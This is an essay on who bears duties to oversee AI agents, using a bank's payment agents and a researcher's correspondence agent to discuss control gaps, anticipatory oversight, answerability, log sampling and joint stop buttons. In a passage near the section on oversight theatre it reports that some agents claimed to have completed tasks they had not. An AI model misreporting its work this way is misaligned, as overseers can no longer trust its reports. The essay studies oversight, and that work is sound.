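The Good Samaritan paradox is a well-known problem for such principles. A doctor can treat a man's stab wounds only if someone has stabbed him, but her duty to treat him doesn't imply that anyone ought to have stabbed him. So we don't always have a duty to bring about what another duty presupposes.

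"Ought implies can" creates a further difficulty. Someone who is unable to stop the fraud has no duty to stop it, so the secondary duty to become able can't be derived from that duty. The derivation can therefore apply only to people who are already able to stop the fraud, and they don't need to become able.

If we assume instead that the reviewer *would* have a duty to stop the fraud if she could, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to enable her to do so. If a passenger collapses on a plane, a doctor on board ought to help, but the other passengers did nothing wrong by not going to medical school. *What Do We Have to Lose* describes Jaap, who believes he ought to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. It would be odd to conclude that he ought to have taken a second job.

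The airline, however, has a duty to train its crew in first aid and carry medical supplies. The passengers and the airline may be equally unable to help in an emergency, so something other than the duty to help must explain why only the airline has a duty to prepare.

### Risk, role and harm

The harm at stake might explain the difference. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* defends an obligation to take part in scientific research partly by appeal to the duty of rescue. Someone on the beach must save a drowning swimmer, but if one person does, the others don't have to. If people have a duty to help develop treatments that don't exist yet, a serious enough harm can give them a reason to create new abilities.

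This explains why protecting customers' savings matters more than avoiding typing errors in receipts, but not why the bank should pay for the reviewers. A rival bank might have better fraud experts and more money, and the harm to the customers would be just as bad no matter who prevented it.

Roles are better at identifying who has to act. Lifeguards have duties to swimmers that most people on the beach don't, partly because they agreed to do the job. O'Reilly's *The Moral Responsibility of Engineers* argues that engineers have a special responsibility because society depends on them for design, and that this responsibility grows with the number of beings whose lives or health are at stake. However, the bank writes its own job descriptions, so it could hardly claim that nobody had a duty to make the review workable because it had given nobody that job.

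Basing the bank's duty on the risk it imposes avoids both problems. Someone who keeps a tiger in his garden ought to build a fence, even if he has never been able to control the tiger and nobody gave him the role of tiger keeper. His neighbour has no such duty, even if she is better at building fences. The owner has a duty not to expose other people to serious danger, and he can fulfil it by building the fence or by not keeping a tiger. The bank likewise exposes its customers to danger when it lets 50 agents move their money, and it can reduce that danger by hiring reviewers or running fewer agents.

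So the secondary duty comes from the bank's duty not to impose unacceptable risks, which existed from the start, and needn't depend on the reviewer's impossible duty. The harm at stake helps determine how much the bank must do, and people's roles determine who must do it. Roles matter most for those who impose no risk themselves, such as a regulator whose job is to protect customers.

### Control gaps

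Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think there are no "responsibility gaps", the cases that worry many philosophers, in which a machine does something that calls for blame but no human can fairly be blamed. In their view, sometimes the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame. In other cases the blame belongs to people further from the scene, such as safety officers who didn't install a guard on a machine that later injured a worker.

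They think the real problem is a lack of control. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Drunk drivers have a control gap because alcohol makes them worse at noticing and responding to what matters. A careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has no control gap, no matter how bad the accident is.

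An agent has a control gap if and only if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, so an AI agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes than a human clerk isn't automatically safe enough.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the duty to avoid or close these gaps the "duty of moral control". It is a second-order duty to make sure that an agent can fulfil its other duties. For machines, it falls on their "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, as opposed to the "operators" who contribute directly to what a system does. Because a gap can exist before it causes an accident, the bank may breach this duty even on a day when no payment is fraudulent.

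There are four ways to close a gap, two of which increase control while the other two reduce the need for it.

- Secure moral agency, so that the agent itself can respond properly to moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume for most of their argument that machines can't yet do this, so the bank can't rely on it.
- Provide meaningful human control, so that people who understand the system can correct it. The bank would give its reviewers enough time and information.
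- Use safety engineering to prevent harm or limit it afterwards. The bank could cap the amount an agent can send, and delay transfers to new accounts so that it can still cancel them.
- Use social control, such as rules about where and how the agent may operate. A regulator could forbid agents to move money out of customers' savings accounts, much as drones may have to keep away from built-up areas.

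The last two show that oversight can become possible without the overseer becoming more capable. If agents can send money only to accounts the bank has already verified, the reviewer no longer has to spot a fraudster's new account number in 36 seconds.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are less helpful on how careful enablers have to be. They say that a control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by its enablers, and that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. If the designers of the care robot that injured Tom took every reasonable precaution, the robot apparently had no control gap, even though it was dangerous to him. We would then need to know which precautions were reasonable before we could tell whether there was a gap. We can use their account to identify who must reduce the risk, but we need other arguments to decide how much reduction is enough.

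### Does unpredictability excuse developers too?

Developers might argue that "ought implies can" excuses them as well. An AI system may keep learning after its release, and even one that doesn't may pursue its goal in ways its developers never expected. If they can't foresee or control what it will do, perhaps they have no duty to prevent the resulting harm. In that case, not only would no one be to blame for the harm, but no one would have had a duty to prevent it.

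Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. An essay in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014) gives the example of the telephone, which its developers intended for business executives but which women at home used to socialize. The essay warns of "paralysis by analysis" if engineers have to consider every social effect of every design decision. It suggests that engineers focus on products with a large market or a big effect on people's lives, and worry less about components, such as gears, that people could use for almost anything.

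But someone can know a lot about a risk without knowing which accident will happen. An insurer knows that some houses will burn down this year, though not which ones. Similarly, the software company can predict that agents will misread some invoices, even if it can't predict which, and it can build a way to stop the agents. So it can have a duty to make errors rarer and easier to correct, even though it has no duty to prevent each one.

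Another reply comes from technology assessment, the study of what a technology may do to society and whether that is acceptable. Assessment can predict consequences, but it can also interpret what a system means to the people who live with it. For example, customers who read that "a person approves every payment" will probably assume that someone has checked the payments. The bank and the software company can work this out in advance without predicting any fraud, and they ought to make the statement true or stop making it.

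The interpretive part can reveal duties that a forecast of losses would miss, but it can't show that a system is safe. For that, developers still need evidence of how often the system fails and how badly. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the difficulty of foreseeing the effects of technology is a reason to be more alert to them, according to American Scientist's *The Obligation to Act* (2021). This seems right as long as being alert means testing and monitoring the system, since worrying about the future doesn't make anyone more able to oversee it.

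The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) raises a different objection. People may be able to decide whether to use an AI system, but they have little control after that. If the decision was justified, taking the risk may not be enough to make them responsible for a bad outcome. That may be true of blame, but the bank decides every morning whether to run the agents again and how many to run. If it learns in March that the agents misread scanned invoices, it can't defend what it does in April by saying that its January decision was reasonable.

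### Dividing the work

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it currently falls on users. A fairer division would give each task to those who have the knowledge and authority to do it.

| Who | What they can provide |
|---|---|
| Provider (the software company) | A stop that works, screens that show the relevant facts, complete logs, and a list of known failures |
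| Deployer (the bank's directors) | Money for reviewers, a limit on the number of agents, and a rule that reviewers may refuse payments |
| Manager | A realistic pace, breaks, training, and a response when reviewers report problems |
| Overseer (the reviewer) | Attendance at training, fitness for work, sensible use of her time, and honest reports |
| Regulator | Minimum standards for all banks, and inspections to check that oversight works |

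This division matters for testing. Mitchell and colleagues note that most deployers can't afford to thoroughly test agents that act over many steps. The software company could do the basic tests once and share the results with every bank that buys its agents. But it can't test how well this bank's reviewers notice errors when working at the bank's pace, so the bank has to do that itself.

Some tasks need several people to do their part. Suppose the reviewer presses "stop" and the agents make no new proposals, but payments already in the queue still go out at midnight. The software company ought to have built a stop that also holds the queue, and the bank ought to have tested it before relying on it. If the manager reprimands anyone who presses "stop" without proof of fraud, reviewers may be too afraid to use it even when it works.

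The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. She can already reject individual payments, but only the bank can give her permission to leave payments unapproved when she has no time to check them. Her manager then has to honour that permission when suppliers phone to complain.

The regulator's role is to keep careful banks from being at a competitive disadvantage. A bank that spends €400,000 a year on eight more reviewers has higher costs than a rival that employs only one. The cost difference doesn't excuse the rival, but a common minimum standard would make it easier for both banks to do what they already ought to.

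The bank also has some choice about how to fulfil its duty. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* makes the general point that a duty to pursue a goal isn't a duty to do everything that serves it. So the bank doesn't have to hire if cheaper precautions work equally well, but if only hiring works, it has to hire or run fewer agents.

### When must the overseer say that the task is impossible?

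A reviewer who can't do the whole task can usually still report that she can't. She ought to do so once she has good reason to believe that her checks leave customers exposed to serious harm, even if no fraud has got through yet. If 100 payments arrive in an hour and she can properly check 12, she has enough evidence to report it by the end of her first shift.

She should tell her manager how many payments arrive, how long a proper check takes, how many payments she leaves unchecked, and what happens to those. Saying only that she is very busy would tell her manager little, because managers hear that all the time. If the bank then doubles the number of agents, she should report again.

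Reporting that the review is failing doesn't release her from the rest of her work, but it means her manager can no longer plead ignorance.

If the manager does nothing, the reviewer may have to go to the bank's risk department or its directors, and in serious cases to the regulator. How much she has to risk depends on the danger. The Online Ethics Center, an ethics resource for engineers, discusses conditions for a duty to act on a known threat. Under these conditions, the people who know most about the threat have the strongest duty, but only if they can help without being harmed or neglecting other important duties, and if nobody else will help. The Center thinks the exemption for people who would be harmed is too generous, and that an engineer ought to be willing to risk her job to prevent a near-certain nuclear meltdown.

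Unchecked payments are less serious than a meltdown, so a reviewer with children to support doesn't have to lose her job over a few duplicate refunds. She might have to if she knew that thieves were emptying pensioners' accounts and nobody else would speak up. But in most cases telling her manager is a small burden, and the bank can make it smaller by promising not to punish her for it.

The bank has to test its reviewers with planted errors to find out whether they are coping. It shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that they are. Like the programmers who missed silent defects, a reviewer may feel confident while she misses fraud, and she can't report a problem she doesn't know about.

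### How much cost is an excuse?

People who didn't create a danger can refuse to prevent it if doing so would demand too much of them, but they may still have to give up quite a lot. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* gives the example of stopping to help someone whose life is at risk, which most people think is a duty even if it means missing a flight.

The bank has to bear higher costs than a passer-by because it created the danger and profits from it. If the tiger's owner can't afford a fence, he isn't allowed to keep the tiger and leave his neighbours in danger. Similarly, the cost of eight more reviewers may excuse the bank from hiring them, but the bank still must not leave customers at an unacceptable risk.

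The bank could instead reduce the number of agents to suit the reviewer it has. With two five-minute checks an hour for each agent, and n agents:

n × 2 × 5 ≤ 60, so n ≤ 6

One reviewer can oversee six agents, or five if she rests for ten minutes every hour. If the bank chooses to run 50 with one reviewer, it can't say that it was unable to arrange proper checks, because it could have done so by giving up the savings from the other 44. Those savings count in favour of running more agents only if the bank can make the extra risk acceptable in some other way, such as by capping payments.

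A heavy burden is a better excuse for people with fewer options. The reviewer doesn't have to pay for her own fraud course or work unpaid evenings to clear the queue. If her manager has no budget for staff, the manager has no duty to hire anyone but must still ask the directors for one.

If the manager needs money before she can hire, someone must have a duty to give it to her, and perhaps someone else must have a duty to make that possible. This chain isn't infinite, because a secondary duty doesn't need another duty to support it. "Ought implies can" requires only that someone is already able to fulfil it, so the chain ends with the first person who can act. At the bank, that is the directors, who can approve the money this week or switch off 44 agents this afternoon.

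In other cases, nobody in the chain can make oversight effective. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to build a screen that reveals a certain kind of fraud. Then nobody has a duty to provide one today, though the software company may have a duty to look for a way to build it. In the meantime, the directors can still forbid the agents to make the kind of payment in which that fraud occurs.

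## Can an oversight duty be met before the system acts?

If the bank's directors forbid the agents from making a certain kind of payment, they can prevent a fraud without anyone spotting it. Baum and colleagues build a general account of oversight on this idea. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets an agent's limits in advance and revises them after inspecting what it did. An overseer could fulfil much of her duty before the agent starts acting faster than she can follow.

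### The secretary agent

The main example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for a researcher who leads a group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed every action properly, she would gain little from the agent.

The group leader could instead review only the overall pattern of the agent's actions, but by the time a pattern is visible, some of the harm has already happened. Suppose the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full slot or an unfamiliar name. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week a disproportionate share of the refusals falls on students who need supervision. No single refusal looks wrong, but the group leader cares about mentoring and would object to the result. Or suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript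 to half a dozen people, each of whom had a plausible reason to see it. If she notices only after they have read it, she can't undo the disclosure.

A human secretary would probably know without being told that students matter to an academic, and the group leader could ask the secretary to make sure. Managers rely on this shared understanding when they delegate, but Baum and colleagues think nobody can count on an AI agent having it. The group leader therefore has to state her commitments explicitly.

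### What the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues call this statement a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which the group leader might fill in as follows:

- Purposes: what the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first when two conflict. It should keep her correspondence moving, but put supervision ahead of interviews.
- Authorisation limits: what the agent may and may not do. It may send out published papers but not unpublished ones.
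- Considerations: the values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles the case, such as her commitment to mentoring.
- Escalation triggers: the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her, such as a second refusal to the same student.

The agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because most rules have exceptions that nobody thinks of in advance. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator of the group leader.

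An agenda also has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build restrictions into its decision-making, or restrict it from outside. For example, a block on outgoing unpublished manuscripts in the university's mail system would keep them private even if the agent misunderstood its instructions.

The group leader writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft in a simulation, and the agent then acts under it. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues call these phases specification, runtime and inspection.

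Through inspection, she can learn about her own commitments as well as the agent's mistakes. She may never have written down that students come first, and may realise how much this matters to her only when she sees a week of refusals. She may also find cases the agenda left undecided, and her students and collaborators can object to choices she thought were fine. Her revisions have to reach the agent quickly, because if Monday's correction takes effect a fortnight later, Friday's inspection will only show how the old agenda worked.

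### Is setting the agenda the whole duty?

Baum and colleagues make a stronger claim, which is that someone who sets and maintains a proper agenda is thereby fulfilling her prospective duty. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person's role gives her a prospective duty to guard against the harms that her activities impose on others, as drivers must guard against collisions.
2. The agenda sets out the reasons that her role gives her, such as her commitment to her students and her institution's confidentiality rules.
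3. When her activity is running an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting and maintaining the agenda, and her role requires nothing further of her.

They conclude that to set and maintain the agenda is to fulfil the duty. If so, nobody has to design an oversight system first and work out afterwards who is responsible for what.

The first premise is plausible, although some duties to guard against harm don't depend on a role, such as that of the man with a tiger in his garden. The second holds only to the extent that the group leader is free to write what her role requires. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer or funder may restrict what she can put in the agenda. Her roles can also conflict, for example if a student urgently needs her on the day a funder expects a report.

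The third premise is the most doubtful. Baum and colleagues limit it in three ways. A perfunctory effort doesn't count as maintaining an agenda. If nobody can properly oversee the agent, the duty requires her to hold off using it. Other people, such as the provider, still have their own duties.

Even with these limits, the premise seems too strong. Suppose a colleague tells the group leader that the agent has just sent a manuscript to the wrong person, though no escalation trigger went off. She ought to phone the recipient at once and ask him to delete it. She could also tell her students that an agent manages her calendar and give them another way to reach her. Both steps guard against the harms in question without setting or revising the agent's agenda.

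Baum and colleagues could reply that these steps are part of maintaining the agenda in a broad sense. They do include "monitoring" in the task, and they want anticipatory oversight to complement intervention. But if maintaining the agenda includes everything that guards against harm, the third premise is true by definition and doesn't help her decide what to do.

More plausibly, setting, inspecting and revising the agenda is a large part of guarding against harm. If so, someone who does it well has done much of her duty, but she must still act on what she happens to learn.

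This weaker conclusion is still useful because it identifies a duty people can fulfil. Someone who can't follow 40 decisions an hour can still decide on Sunday evening that manuscripts should stay private. At the bank, however, the reviewer can't set the agents' limits but her managers can, so most of this duty falls on them. Baum and colleagues' account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, so it doesn't settle how the managers should divide the duty.

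### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the group leader's agenda was adequate and she inspected the agent's work conscientiously, but a collaborator's confidential draft leaked through an interaction nobody could have foreseen. She is not to blame, but Baum and colleagues think she still owes the collaborator an answer.

They rely here on what Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls strict moral answerability. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prospective duty to guard against that type of harm. "Strict" means she needn't have been at fault.

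Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents can demand that the driver explain what happened and how he took care, even if they already know he wasn't at fault. A short answer may be enough, but dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be disrespectful.

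To explain why, Kiener adapts Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver did all he could to avoid hitting anyone, but he still killed a child, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof.

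English law contains something similar. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) describes a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, she must answer in court once the prosecution proves the sale, but she can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. This makes her strictly answerable for the sale but not strictly liable for it. The paper argues that people are usually strictly answerable in everyday life too. Someone who knocks over a friend's vase owes an explanation, even if a running child pushed him into it.

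The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the lorry driver. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a driver who did nothing wrong has no judgement to reconsider. He also thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. They had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

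Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no opportunity to save the child at the moment of the accident, but he had earlier opportunities to take precautions, such as a brake check. The reason for checking the brakes is that lorries can kill people, so by having the brakes checked he was already responding to the reason against running someone over. The group leader had an earlier opportunity each time she wrote or revised the agenda.

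Shoemaker could respond that because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, she is answerable for the precautions but not for the leak. In practice this would make little difference, because either way she has to tell the collaborator how she tried to protect the draft. But it would be odd for her to describe her precautions without acknowledging that her own agent had leaked the draft, which supports Kiener's view.

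By Kiener's test, the bank reviewer is also answerable for a fraudulent payment that she had no way to recognise, since she approved it and had a duty to look for fraud. She may owe the customer no more than an explanation such as "I looked at this payment, and nothing on my screen suggested fraud." Her managers have much more to explain, because they decided what the agents could do and had far more opportunities to take precautions.

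Kiener recognises that many people may be answerable when an AI system causes harm, including engineers, testers, users and executives. It is impractical to question them all, and arbitrary to pick a few. He suggests that it may be appropriate to start with those most responsible. At the bank, those are the managers. If the bank lets customers question only the reviewer, she will shield the managers from having to answer, even if nobody blames her.

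Some critics may object that having to explain oneself isn't real responsibility. Kiener responds that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, it is unclear why we would need to blame anyone who wasn't at fault. That seems right about blame, but an explanation doesn't restore the customer's savings. Baum and colleagues accept that who should pay compensation is a separate question.

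### Four failures and who answers for them

When the secretary agent does something the group leader would reject, it helps to know where the process went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, illustrated below with examples from the students' meetings.

| Failure | What might have happened | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never put supervision requests first | The group leader |
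| Translation | She did, but the software didn't pass her instruction on in a form the agent could use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent had a usable instruction but declined the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The refusals went on for months before anyone noticed | The group leader if she didn't read the logs, the provider if they were unreadable |

The group leader may have a good answer even if the failure was hers. She could justify the refusals by showing that the meetings she kept were more urgent. Or she could admit that her agenda was inadequate but offer the excuse that she couldn't reasonably have known how often her students asked at short notice. If she can do neither, the student may fairly blame her.

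She and the provider each owe the student a full answer. A failure by the provider doesn't release her from that duty, and she owes her answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular request.

These failures may be hard to tell apart. If she wrote "look after my students" and the agent declined their requests, the provider could call the instruction vague, and she could reply that any competent secretary would have understood it. They could run the same requests again with a clearer instruction. If the agent still declines them, the wording wasn't the problem. If it accepts them, they still have to settle whether the original wording should have been enough, which depends partly on what the provider had led her to expect.

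Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing tasks they hadn't completed. Someone who inspects only an agent's own reports would miss this.

### Oversight for show

An organisation could write a thoughtful agenda, hold regular inspections and file the records without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They accept their proposal doesn't prevent it, but think it makes the pretence easier to detect.

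An auditor could change one of the limits in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the agenda isn't controlling the agent. The auditor could also ask what the organisation has revised because of its inspections. If the agenda hasn't changed after 50,000 actions, nobody has been reading the logs, unless the agenda was unusually good from the start.

### Luck

Another objection is that the proposal makes responsibility depend on luck. Negligence law does too, as Zipursky points out in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*. A careless driver has to pay damages only if someone is hurt.

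Suppose two group leaders write equally careful agendas, but a manuscript leaks from only one of the groups. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader of that group is answerable without being at fault, so bad luck doesn't make her careful agenda negligent. That is correct, but luck still determines which leader has to face an angry collaborator. This is much less unfair than undeserved blame, and it is hard to see how to avoid it without telling the collaborator that nobody owes him an explanation.

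Hindsight is a more serious danger. After a leak, the missing rule will seem obvious, and people may treat its absence as carelessness. As with overseers, the fair test is whether other careful people, writing agendas for similar agents before the leak, would also have left the rule out.

### When the logs are too long to read

Anticipatory oversight also takes a lot of time. Baum and colleagues admit that it will fail if the person has no support, however good the software is. They leave open how well inspection works as the number of actions grows, and at what point people stop paying attention.

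If the secretary agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours, it produces 320 log entries a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take the group leader two hours and 40 minutes. At the bank, checking every payment afterwards would take as long as checking it beforehand, so no single person has a duty to check all of them.

But inspection doesn't have to cover everything. A simple count of refusals by type of sender would reveal the problem with the students in a minute. The group leader can also read a random sample. If a problem affects a proportion q of the agent's actions and she reads n entries at random, the probability that her sample includes at least one example is approximately:

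1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If she reads 60 entries, which takes half an hour, she has about a 95% chance of coming across a problem that affects one action in 20. For a problem that affects one in 1,000, her chance is only about 6%, and she would have to read some 3,000 entries to raise it to 95%. She would also have to recognise the problem when she saw it, which the programmers who missed silent defects often failed to do.

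Sampling works well for frequent problems that do little harm each time. It is a poor defence against a rare transfer that empties a customer's account, because the inspector probably won't find it, and if she does, the money will already be gone. The bank has to deal with such transfers in advance, by capping payments or having the agents hand certain decisions to a person.

However, if the agents refer too many decisions to the reviewer, she will again have more than she can review. Yan's experiment suggests that people who set rules in advance often choose to be consulted.

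Software could summarise the logs, but an overseer who relies on a summary needs a way to check its accuracy. Baum and colleagues insist that the person responsible must be able to read the records herself, and that a million justifications no human can read are not good enough. If the group leader can't keep up with even a sensible sample of the logs, she can give the agent less to do, for example by letting it schedule meetings but not decline them.

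## Who has a duty when no single person can prevent the harm?

A person who can't keep up with an agent can often solve the problem herself by giving it less to do. But preventing some harms takes several people. Suppose the bank sets the 50 agents to halt only if two reviewers press "stop" within a minute of each other, so that no one person can freeze all its payments by mistake. The agents begin to empty customers' accounts, and neither reviewer presses the button. Together they could have stopped the agents in seconds, but neither could have done it alone, so by "ought implies can" neither had a duty to stop the agents alone.

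A collective obligation is a duty that several people hold together and that none of them could fulfil alone. If such duties exist, the two reviewers may have breached one. Philosophers disagree about who can hold these duties and what it means for a group to be able to do something.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Good records can show who did what, but they don't help assign responsibility if no single person's contribution made a difference.

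Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, discuss an example by Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so each person can say that the other two doses would have poisoned it anyway. Van de Poel and Sand still think all three are equally responsible. They suggest that a person has enough control over an outcome if her action would make the difference in at least one possible situation. Each person in the example meets this test, because her dose would have made the difference if one of the others had stayed at home. Van de Poel and Sand accept that the test may be too weak.

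Each polluter had a simple duty not to pour anything into the lake, and could have fulfilled it without anyone's help. The reviewers' case is harder because pressing "stop" achieves nothing unless the other reviewer presses it too.

The same problem can arise between organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that when one company's agents deal with another's, there can be failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a payment may look proper in both the bank's records and the supplier's, and only someone who compares the two could recognise it as a duplicate.

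### Can an organisation have a duty of its own?

Philosophers such as Stephanie Collins and David Copp think that an organised group, such as a company, can have duties of its own. One reason is that a group can make a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose the bank's three directors agree to add more agents only if the reviewers have enough time, the screens show enough information and the software is well tested. They vote on each condition separately:

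| | Enough time? | Good screens? | Well tested? | Add more agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank adds more agents, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set out an argument of Copp's about cases where an organisation does something wrong but everyone who took part has an excuse. Copp finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be. It must then be the kind of thing that can respond to moral reasons and have duties.

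Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that people with an excuse for what they did may still be to blame for something they did earlier. The directors may have voted honestly, but they chose a voting procedure that could produce a decision they all opposed, and perhaps they should have noticed that it could. If so, Copp's argument doesn't show that the bank is to blame as well.

This is a good reply to the argument about blame, but it largely doesn't affect the case for prospective duties. A bank can promise to refund defrauded customers and still owe the refunds after every director who made the promise has retired. So it makes sense to say the bank has duties, as long as it is also clear which staff must act on them.

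### Can strangers have a duty together?

In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) imagines four removal men who drop a piano on a child in a stairwell. The child will die unless all four men lift it together. Their company has a duty to lift the piano, and each man has a duty to take a share of the weight that suits his strength and to try to persuade the others to take theirs.

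Suppose the removal men run away and four strangers happen to be passing. According to Lawford-Smith, Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people may be to blame for failing to form a group that could act. Anne Schwenkenbecher goes further and argues in *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) that random individuals can hold a duty jointly. In *Getting Our Act Together*, she explains that they hold it without forming a single collective agent. On this view the strangers, like the two reviewers, have a duty to do together what none of them could do alone.

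Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* supports this view with the example of a sinking boat. Some passengers can easily swim to land and others can't swim at all. If enough of the swimmers jump out, the crew can get everyone else ashore, but no single swimmer can save the boat by jumping, and there is no time to hold a meeting. Wringe thinks the swimmers still ought to jump, and that if the others drown, the swimmers can't say "We had no obligation, because we couldn't have saved them." A duty that the swimmers hold together would explain why each ought to jump.

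The main objection is that a set of strangers isn't an agent. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, argues that having an ability means being able to choose to use it, and that several people without a common will can't choose anything as a group. She accepts that people can do things together, but thinks a joint ability is a relation between them rather than a property they have as a plurality. If she is right, the swimmers still shouldn't stay in the boat, but defenders of joint duties need a different account of the ability those duties presuppose.

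### Or do only individuals have duties?

Alternatively, each stranger may have a duty of her own, either to contribute or to help organise the others. Collins uses the term "collectivization duty" for the duty to form a group that can act. Lawford-Smith points out that a group that doesn't exist yet can't owe anybody anything. In her view, the strangers ought to form one because it would be good if someone lifted the piano, not because their future group already has a duty to lift it.

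This view has the advantage of specifying what each person should do. But Lawford-Smith notices a regress. Nobody can form a group alone, so perhaps each stranger has a duty to organise only if she believes others will join in, and a duty to persuade them only if she believes they will listen. In practice, one person can usually break the deadlock without anyone's permission by shouting "You take that corner!"

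It is harder to say what went wrong when everyone stands by. If each stranger neglected only her own small duty to speak up, four minor failures seem to add up to a child's death. A joint duty better explains the failure, since together they could have saved the child and didn't. Wringe (2025) argues in *What Can We Do?* that a kind of collective regret can be appropriate in such cases, even if no agent could have prevented the harm, provided that people could have formed a group that would have prevented it.

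Both views therefore seem useful, the joint duty for describing what the people in the stairwell owe the child and the individual duties for describing how each of them should start.

### What does it mean for a group to be able to do something?

Lawford-Smith works out a group's abilities from those of its members. A removal company can lift a piano if each man can lift his share. Her more controversial example is the German army under Hitler, which had the weapons and training for a coup. But any soldier who began to plan one would probably have confided in an informer and been executed. She concludes that, for all practical purposes, the soldiers couldn't do their parts, so the army had no duty to overthrow Hitler.

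Wringe disagrees. If every soldier had tried in the right way, they would have stopped Hitler, so in one sense they could have stopped him together. He also thinks we might expect the soldiers to feel ashamed that they didn't, which would make more sense if they had a duty to.

Felix Pinkert's account, as Wringe presents it, puts more weight on what people believe. A group is immediately able to do something only if exactly one way of doing it stands out and each member believes her part in it is necessary. A group that doesn't meet these conditions may still be able to act in stages. If its members know that a short meeting would produce a plan, and they can hold the meeting, they are able to do what the plan requires.

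Wringe rejects the requirement about beliefs as a test for excuses. One good reason to be cautious about the requirement is that it could let a group escape a duty by never thinking about what it could do. But Pinkert's account explains why a group may fail even when everyone is strong enough and willing, since its members may not know which of several plans the others are following.

### Two buttons and one minute

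Lawford-Smith's rule for cases in which everyone has to act is that each person ought to do her share unless she reasonably believes that at least one other person won't. For the first reviewer, let P mean that she presses "stop" and R that she reasonably believes her colleague won't. Her duty is then:

O(P or R)

Under the rule, her duty to press does not depend on whether she believes he will. If it did, she could escape the duty by refusing to believe it, even while he stood with his finger on the button.

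Suppose the two reviewers sit in different buildings, and an alarm tells both of them that the agents are emptying customers' accounts.

**They can communicate.** Either can phone the other and say "Press now." Together they can halt the agents, so they have a joint duty to do so. Each has a duty to phone or answer, and then press. If she phones and he ignores the call because he is watching football, he has breached his duty. She has done part of hers, but should still press in case he does too.

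**They cannot communicate.** The phones are down, but both have heard the alarm, and pressing at once is the obvious thing to do. By Pinkert's test they can still halt the agents, so each has a duty to press.

She may wonder whether he is at his desk. She should compare the expected loss with the expected cost, as she would when deciding whether to hold a suspicious payment. If pressing together would prevent a €20,000 loss and a wasted press costs €100 in paperwork, she ought to press even if there is only a 1% chance that he will. "He probably won't" is therefore a poor excuse when doing one's share costs so little, because she would have to be almost certain that he won't.

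Without an alarm, they may not be able to coordinate. Suppose each knows only that they must halt the agents at some point in the next hour, and each button locks after one press. If both choose a moment at random, the probability that they press within a minute of each other is:

1 − (59/60)² ≈ 0.03

They then have no duty to succeed, though each ought to make a sensible guess. The bank could have enabled them to succeed by writing a rule such as "If you can't reach each other, press at the next quarter-hour." It had a duty to write such a rule because it designed a control that needs two people.

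**One is unwilling.** They can talk again, but he says he won't press because a halt would cost him his bonus. He still has a duty to press, since unwillingness isn't inability. He also can't truthfully say he was unable to stop the theft, because she was ready and the agents would have halted if he had pressed.

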